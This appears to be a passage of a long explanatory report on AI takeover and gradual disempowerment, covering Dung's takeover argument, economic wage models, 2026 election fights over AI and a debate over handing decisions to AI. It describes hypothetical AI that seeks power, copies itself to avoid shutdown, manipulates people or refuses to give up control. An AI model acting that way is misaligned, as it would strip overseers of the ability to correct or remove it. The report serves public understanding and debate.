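A further step, that the AI will succeed, is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

Dung defends the first premise by pointing to how much language models improved as developers made them larger. AI has advanced so much since 2024 that this premise is now easier to accept. The second premise relies on the money and military power that AI could bring. A ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons, which take a large state project to build, contribute little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous.

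The third premise requires only one failure. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Developers normally learn from failures, but they might not get another chance after this one. The fourth premise rests on the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that has more resources and that nobody can switch off. People have destroyed gorilla populations because they wanted the space, without any hostility toward the animals.

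Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking count against the fourth premise. An advanced AI might have mixed motives, as people do, and some might restrain it. Dung replies that mixed motives need not be friendly. Cappelen and colleagues mention research showing that some standard arguments for power-seeking fail if one knows nothing about an AI's goals. They also accept that countries with conflicting aims rarely destroy each other, but note that deterrence works only between opponents of roughly comparable strength.

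Under Dung's definition of "capable", an AI that would lose to nine loyal ones is not capable of disempowering humanity, which creates a problem for the third premise. Having more developers makes it more likely that one will build a misaligned system, but it may also make it less likely that any one system could defeat the rest. Cappelen and colleagues report that Dung has suggested elsewhere that humanity might survive this way. They add that the misaligned systems might be stronger, because making an AI safe could also make it less capable.

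The conclusion is also sensitive to small doubts. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 50% each it is 6%, which would still be alarming. Dung treats the result as a minimum, since humanity could lose control in other ways.

Although Dung writes about disempowerment, the argument describes an AI takeover, and Dung thinks its most likely form is extinction. If the argument is right, AI is a distinct risk in its cause and mechanism, and reducing the risk would take alignment research that no other danger requires. The argument doesn't show that people could lose control to obedient AI.

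### Whether people could still turn back

The loss of control might be irreversible, which is another reason to treat AI as a special case. Swoboda and colleagues examine the opposite view, that people would have many opportunities to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised people simply not to build an all-powerful, malevolent computer. Blake Richards and colleagues have argued that even a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until the whole economy was automated, because it would need them to supply it with energy and chips.

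Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get what it needed by hacking or manipulation, and could copy itself to avoid being shut down. They have more hope of halting development before anyone builds one, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading AI company adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

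Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem for this view, because no single decision would create a fully automated economy, and people might come to depend on it too heavily to go back. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though unrest has usually delayed it. But they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law partly motivated by worries about automation. A government can evidently protect a human job for decades, although employing petrol station attendants costs a state far less than going without AI would.

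## The case that societies adapt and resist

New Jersey's petrol law is a small example of people holding back automation. Some researchers think accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how often this happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to absorb AI slowly and keep people in charge of it. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects more conflict. The American elections of November 2026 offer some evidence about both views, though from a country whose economy and government still need people.

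### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Their later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that by "normal" they mean that people decide what to do with the technology and that this takes a long time, not that AI is mundane or predictable.

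New AI methods can appear quickly, but someone then has to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading.

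Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger lies in how much power people give AI, not in how intelligent it is. They would limit each system's access to what its task requires, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because either that person would approve decisions without checking them or the organization would lose to a less careful competitor.

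In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. Factory work has already changed in this way, from manual labour to monitoring machines. Truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, which are harder to automate than motorway driving. If enough such jobs appear, people will keep the wages and bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

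Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the self-driving car industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. People know whom to blame when a car crashes, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done.

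The harms of gradual disempowerment would be much more like those of social media than those of car crashes. When a company replaces its staff with reliable AI, there is no accident for a regulator to investigate, and the people who lose influence are mostly not its customers. Slow adoption doesn't refute the hypothesis, since Kulveit and colleagues also assume gradual change. It gives people more time to respond, but they might not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to concentrate power and weaken democracy unless people act, though they doubt that the result would be existential. Their forecast covers a world with AI far more advanced than it was in 2025, but they decline to predict what comes after that, when people would be most likely to lose control.

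Other critics attack different parts of the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish doubts that adoption will stay slow. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones without many of the usual obstacles, because neither wants to fall behind.

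### How their forecasts have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs has held up so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), disagreed with them about safety but accepted their view of the labour market. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) lists his reasons: economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But this is weak evidence, because someone who expected mass automation in the 2030s would also have predicted little disruption in 2026.

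Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. Kapoor's team tested this by giving an AI system the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write a paper, which the original researchers then graded. Its two papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* report. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and overrated its own work.

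In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

AI does better on shorter and more clearly defined work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In March they completed 23%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Their forecast is still right about open-ended research, but it might not be for long at the rate agents are improving.

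Two of their bolder predictions remain in dispute. They think AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays such a large part that the best human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. They also think AI won't be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise one study in which the most that persuasion led anyone to give up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity and which many people would have donated anyway. The reply that conceded the point about jobs predicts that both predictions will prove wrong.

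The 2026 essays are less confident about governments. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building "resilience", the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as better defences for hospitals and power grids. They argue that the slow pace of adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use AI in attacks without first reorganising a company. Yet they found little federal action, even on measures that most sides support, such as independent audits. This inaction is a problem for a theory that relies on institutions to decide what AI may do.

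### The feedback that gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the risk worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that reinforce one another's failures, and Kasirzadeh describes small harms that add up to a collapse. Neither gives much attention to feedback in which growing harm provokes a response that reduces it. Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could slow AI, redirect it or speed it up.

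How people interpret events can affect what happens next. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the reaction to layoffs may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether people think it did.

Beliefs can then lead people to mobilise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. But he also expects people whose income depends on AI to mobilise against them, and imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

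Early choices can also be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. The United States once had more than twenty railway gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them standard. Decisions about whether to publish AI models, or what rules to train into them, could last just as long, and could preserve either a safeguard or a harmful dependence.

Countries will also make different choices about AI. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the effect of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how companies use AI. If so, disempowerment might not be global. But the Party's control over AI wouldn't necessarily give Chinese citizens any more influence over it.

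Jedlička's last two mechanisms are psychological. People may become attached to AI. Nozawa and colleagues found that children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that couldn't speak. People may also show reactance, the urge to recover a freedom they feel someone is taking away. A person raised partly by a machine might defend it or rebel against it. Jedlička has evidence that both mechanisms exist but not of which would prevail, so they widen the range of possible futures without making resistance more likely than acceptance.

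Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. It would begin when people reacted strongly enough to what they expected that they changed the course of AI itself. Predicting that AI will take over could then lead people to prevent it. An uprising could also fail and entrench the existing order for decades. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he offers no way to predict when it would.

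### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Supporters and opponents of stronger AI regulation both mobilised in the 2026 midterm elections for Congress. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on behalf of AI interests across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both sides also put money into state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

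The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. From January 2027, that law will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to keep Bores out of Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

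In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, and candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of them. Cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent, so these losses are better evidence about the influence of cryptocurrency money than of AI money.

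Voters also sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in 40 of 41 local measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where 71% of people in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on building more. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that in Texas the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions, and that the new senator wants to end a data-centre tax break projected to cost almost $3.3 billion.

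This is good evidence against the idea that people will passively accept whatever AI companies do. It also shows that a rich industry can't simply buy elections while voters have reason to oppose it. It fits other parts of Jedlička's account less well. The AI company Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, so the main fight over candidates was partly between AI companies and their investors, rather than between loyalists and radicals. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI dispute had supported them. This suggests that party mattered more than AI in many races.

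The votes on data centres did not amount to a social singularity either, because voters were reacting to nearby buildings rather than to the expected arrival of superintelligence. Trapnell and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, both report that voters were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and local control. The RAISE Act is closer to what Jedlička has in mind, because legislators passed it partly in anticipation of harm, but it regulates AI development without stopping it.

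### Whether resistance changes the direction or only the speed

Resistance changes the direction of events only if it grows along with what people are resisting. A town that bans data centres may just send them to another town, and bans on new data centres don't close the more than 200 already operating in Ohio.

The earlier example of firms that delegate their decisions to AI shows the difference. They start with 1% of a market and grow by 30% a year relative to other firms, so they hold half the market after about 18 years. A fixed burden, such as a tax that cuts their advantage to 15%, delays this to about year 33 but doesn't prevent it.

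Suppose instead that people resist more as these firms spread, through strikes, boycotts and new laws, so that each percentage point of market share takes half a point off the firms' initial 30-point growth advantage. The firms stop gaining share at 60% of the market, because 30 − 0.5 × 60 = 0. Now suppose that fear of a foreign rival makes the government tolerate only half as much resistance. Each point of share then removes only a quarter of a point, and even at 100% of the market the advantage would be 30 − 0.25 × 100 = 5 points, so the firms would keep growing until they held almost the whole market. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how foreign competition could weaken resistance enough that it only slows the firms' spread instead of stopping it.

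Narayanan and Kapoor don't see why countries would race to adopt AI carelessly, since most accidents would harm the country that caused them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and that public opposition severely held back nuclear power in many countries. Nuclear power is probably the best precedent for public resistance changing a technology's course. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where countries have the strongest reason to race. Their argument is also about accidents. A government that let AI replace its workers might gain wealth and strength while its citizens lost influence, so it wouldn't necessarily see this as a harm.

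National limits also don't stop other countries from developing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months, so a country that restrained its developers could soon face competitors with similar systems. Jedlička expects countries to take different approaches, but doesn't explain how a cautious country would remain cautious if a less cautious neighbour grew much faster. Some countries might accept slower growth, and an agreement between rivals would make that easier.

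Kulveit and colleagues would also object that the example assumes people can resist harder as AI spreads. If AI also replaces the workers who strike and the taxpayers the state relies on, each new point of market share could weaken resistance. The voters of 2026 still had jobs, paid taxes and could remove politicians from office, so their success doesn't show what people could do without that leverage. But it suggests that people can get laws passed while they have leverage, and lock-in might keep some of those laws in force after they lose it.

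## The case for handing decisions to AI, and the replies

Some people who work on AI would welcome a deliberate handover of control to AI, provided the AI was well aligned. Voters who oppose data centres and researchers who fear a coup both assume, by contrast, that losing control to AI would be bad.

### Why some people want a handover

In 2025, in the same notes that questioned whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger, Tom Davidson raised the possibility that a well-aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than human leaders. Keeping people in charge would then have a downside. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in a country, and self-driving cars would kill 10,000. Keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Supporters of a handover apply the same reasoning to medicine, disaster prevention and eventually government, where bad decisions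 can kill far more people than bad driving does.

The case for handing decisions to AI is weaker for government than for driving. Researchers can compare road deaths under human and AI drivers, but they can't run a country twice to see whether a human or an AI governs it better, and people disagree about what a better result would be.

Wanting to hand control to AI is different from wanting AI to replace humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the wish for replacement "successionism" in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover* and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes it, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026). "Handoverism" is the view that human interests come first and that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander finds this plausible. In the version he seems to favour, people would satisfy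 themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, quotes that proposal in *Handing over humanity* (2026) and asks how people could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the view is even more common among core staff inside those companies. Her estimate comes from a newcomer's conversations in San Francisco, not a survey, and it includes people who are only resigned to the idea. One AI developer told her that rule by AI was not his "preferred outcome", but was much better than everyone dying.

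### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about the idea on November 25, 2026. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported a widespread belief at Anthropic that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. They thought refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

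The article also connected this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in a February interview with the *New York Times* that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. But Mills also reported his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they would make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

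Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and co-wrote the strategy paper that warned of an "erosion of control", wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

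Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, *Newsweek*) reports that Axios stood by its story.

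The two accounts conflict less than the quarrel suggests, because Mills mostly described what some employees thought about some decisions, while Amodei denied a much broader view that the headline had put in terms of free will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the article's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff", though he may have expected one without wanting it. Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks in his reply.

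Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on how AI will change society, told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought it was good. Ball works for a competitor. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected his description of the view as a "silent consensus". Altman and Amodei have both called handing society over to AI "a terrible idea".

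### Completing a task and governing a society

Amodei distinguished in his reply between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, on which he has mixed views. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, he thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many cases and would save a lot of lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself.

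An AI that allocates public money falls somewhere between the two. Amodei himself considered something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to their judgment of what makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

An imaginary county council has £10 million to spend on health. An extra year of healthy life costs £10,000 in the main town and £20,000 in the remote villages. If the council tells an AI to buy as many healthy years as possible, the AI spends everything in the town and gets 1,000. Splitting the money equally between the town and the villages would produce 750. The council chose the goal, so the AI has only carried out a task.

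Now suppose the council tells the AI only to spend the money well. The AI must decide whether giving the villagers their half is worth losing 250 healthy years. If it counts a healthy year in the villages as *w* years in the town, the villages offer better value whenever *w* is greater than 2. Choosing *w* is a political decision about what the county owes people who live far from a hospital, and the arithmetic that follows is the same whoever makes that decision.

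So Amodei's distinction works if the council sets *w* and the AI does the sums. But a real budget contains thousands of such choices, and busy councillors would probably ask the AI to suggest the values. If they couldn't follow its reasons and approved whatever it proposed, the AI would be governing the county, even though each step looked like a task. Kulveit expects something similar to happen to officials in general. The share of a job the AI does therefore matters less than whether people can understand its trade-offs, overrule it and take the job back.

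Yuval Noah Harari, in comments quoted by Castro, similarly worried that within 5 to 20 years nobody would understand finance, politics or science any more. Elections could continue, but voters wouldn't understand the choices in front of them.

AI research also falls between a task and government, and the problem has already arisen there. Writing software is one of Amodei's examples of a task, but software for training the next AI could affect who controls every later system. Amodei said Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times noted that he didn't say where the limit should be, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

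### Whether an AI could have legitimate authority

If an AI would govern better, one influential theory gives it a fairly strong claim to authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. A patient has reason to take the right dose of a medicine and is more likely to do so by listening to a pharmacist. An AI could earn authority in the same way, one subject at a time. But Raz later added the condition that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would say that choosing whom to marry fails this condition. Opponents of a handover can say the same about choosing the direction of a society, though supporters could reasonably disagree when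 lives are at stake.

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), denied that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. Doctors know more about diet than most people, but they can't order anyone to eat vegetables. Estlund thought political authority needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Choosing an AI ruler would be difficult by this standard, because reasonable people would disagree about which company's system to trust and whose values it should have.

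Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers an objection that would apply even to a perfectly kind AI. Pettit argued that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A supporter of handover might answer that a fully aligned AI is unlike a master, since its design would make it serve people's interests. That reply has some force against Pettit's original definition. But in later work he argued that freedom requires the people themselves to control whoever governs them, and people couldn't control an AI that they were unable to understand or remove.

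Democracies also expect rulers to give reasons that citizens can assess. Courts, parliaments and journalists are supposed to check power separately, so that one can catch what another misses. All of them depend on somebody understanding what the government is doing. If an AI's decisions were too complicated for anyone to follow, these checks could all weaken at once. Limiting an AI to a narrow area and keeping institutions that could take over if it failed would both help, but neither would make its reasons easier to understand.

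Voters could consent to a handover, which would answer part of the objection. However, Teslo argues that a permanent transfer could stop later generations from making their own choices, according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026). John Stuart Mill made a related argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom can't allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their future freedom. Constitutions bind later generations too, but most include a way to change the rules. A handover that voters had to renew every five years would be much easier to justify, as long as they could still refuse in practice.

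### A mistake that nobody could undo

The argument from saved lives can also favour delay if people can't reverse a handover. Suppose that AI government saved a million lives a year but carried a 1% risk of a permanent catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people. If people waited ten years to test the AI, about 10 million would die whom it would have saved. If the tests cut the risk to 0.5%, they would save 40 million lives on average, so waiting would be better. If they cut it only to 0.9%, they would save 8 million, and waiting would be slightly worse.

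These numbers are invented, and they count only people alive today. Including the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate would favour waiting even if testing reduced the risk by only a tiny amount. Supporters could reply that waiting is also risky, because human leaders might start a nuclear war in the meantime or a less careful developer might build a misaligned AI first.

People would also need to predict from tests how an AI will behave in the distant future. Teslo argues that people who gave up oversight couldn't know whether a superintelligent system would remain aligned with them. An AI that governed well for ten years might later change, or meet a situation that nobody had tested. People can recall a self-driving car after a bad crash, but an AI government that controlled the army and the power supply might refuse to leave.

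### Whether safety and comfort would be enough

Teslo objects to handing decisions to AI even if nothing goes wrong. She says people would be comfortably maintained in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, which she thinks is closer to dystopia than utopia. Elon Musk has predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", which can be well cared for but don't make the family's decisions. Teslo also doubts that anyone has a satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

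The loss may be smaller than it sounds for any one person. A single vote almost never decides a national election, and many people live happily while ignoring politics. People would mostly lose a collective power, the ability of millions to remove a government they dislike. Someone who values that power only because it prevents bad government should trade it for a ruler certain to be good, but anyone who thinks people should shape their own society should refuse, however good the ruler. Surveys and experiments can't settle this disagreement, but they could show which view most people hold. Williams says that a handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify one by consent.

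### Rules that put human control first

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026, two months before the dispute. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the draft, an AI in the county that found a way to save more lives by moving money the council had reserved for something else would have to leave the money alone. Supporters of a handover would say that people died because of that rule.

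The code is more specific than the slogans Amodei complained about, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against those slogans. Anthropic's constitution for Claude shares some of the code's purpose, since Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Such rules can stop a model from taking control but can't stop people from handing it over. The council could keep the right to switch its AI off but never dare to use that right. Putting human control first also doesn't settle which humans should have it.

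Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover if they build superintelligence. He thinks the other proposals are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

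OpenAI has moved some way towards keeping people involved. In October 2025, it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It has since described a "tandem" of humans and machines instead, and Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Working in tandem keeps people in control only as long as they can tell when the machines are wrong.

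## Whether income and spending still depend on people

Pay for work makes up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. Economists have modelled how the economy could stop depending on people's work, and recent data give some idea of whether this has begun.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more than adding up numbers. In its model, machines take over harder tasks over time until, perhaps, they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do everything people can.

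In this model, automation raises wages at first. Suppose machines can roast and deliver coffee but can't serve it. Cafés can now get more coffee than their staff can serve, so an extra barista is worth more than before. But as machines learn more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine would cost. Because workers can switch jobs, wages fall for everyone.

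The paper's formula gives the results below for an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour. If machines can do a fraction *f* of all tasks, output is *Y* = 1 / (*f*²/10 + (1 − *f*)²) and the wage is (*Y*(1 − *f*))². Output and the wage stay constant once *f* reaches 10/11.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
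| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then fall by almost four-fifths, so rising wages today don't rule out a later collapse. The labour share falls from the start, even while wages are still rising.

The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, companies would build more machines, which would make human work scarce again and push wages up. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the values they use, and if there are always harder tasks left for people, wages grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse above that rate. Wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and by 6% if they take over 15%.

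If human tasks run out, wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulation where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages collapse shortly before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year.

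If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even if there are always tasks left for people. But wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

The model also has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work. Any wages it loses come back to it as profits, so it can always afford to buy what the economy produces. The model therefore can't show whether people without capital would lose their spending power, which is the part of the argument that worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

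### What happens when computing power can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages in this scenario, because hiring someone frees computers for other uses. But if it takes $20,000 of computing a year to replace an accountant, no company will pay an accountant more than that.

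The labour share can fall towards zero even if nobody's pay falls. Suppose wages total 50 units in an economy that produces 100. If output grows by 10% a year and wages stay the same, the labour share drops below 5% after 25 years.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed supply of human labour would hold back growth. So the gains from trade that many economists count on don't protect the labour share. People may always keep some supplementary work to themselves, but the cost of computing limits their pay there too.

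Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. The computing power of computers has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007. At that rate, they would match human brains in about 30 to 40 years, though the AI boom may well make it sooner. The comparison is crude, since a computer may need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

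Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since otherwise they could set up an AI-free zone and produce as they did before. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result. In the table, the wage after full automation is the same as the wage before any automation, and far below its peak. Restrepo's starting point is likewise an economy with no computing power, so his result doesn't rule out a steep fall from today's wages. He notes that the argument fails if AI competes with the zone for land or energy, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

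The move to this world could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, says that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI they "would not be missed". People would then lose implicit control over the economy, even if everyone were richer.

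### What the American figures show

The American labour share is already at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of what businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of all income earned in the country, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 that they made up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that the share going to corporate profits reached a record high.

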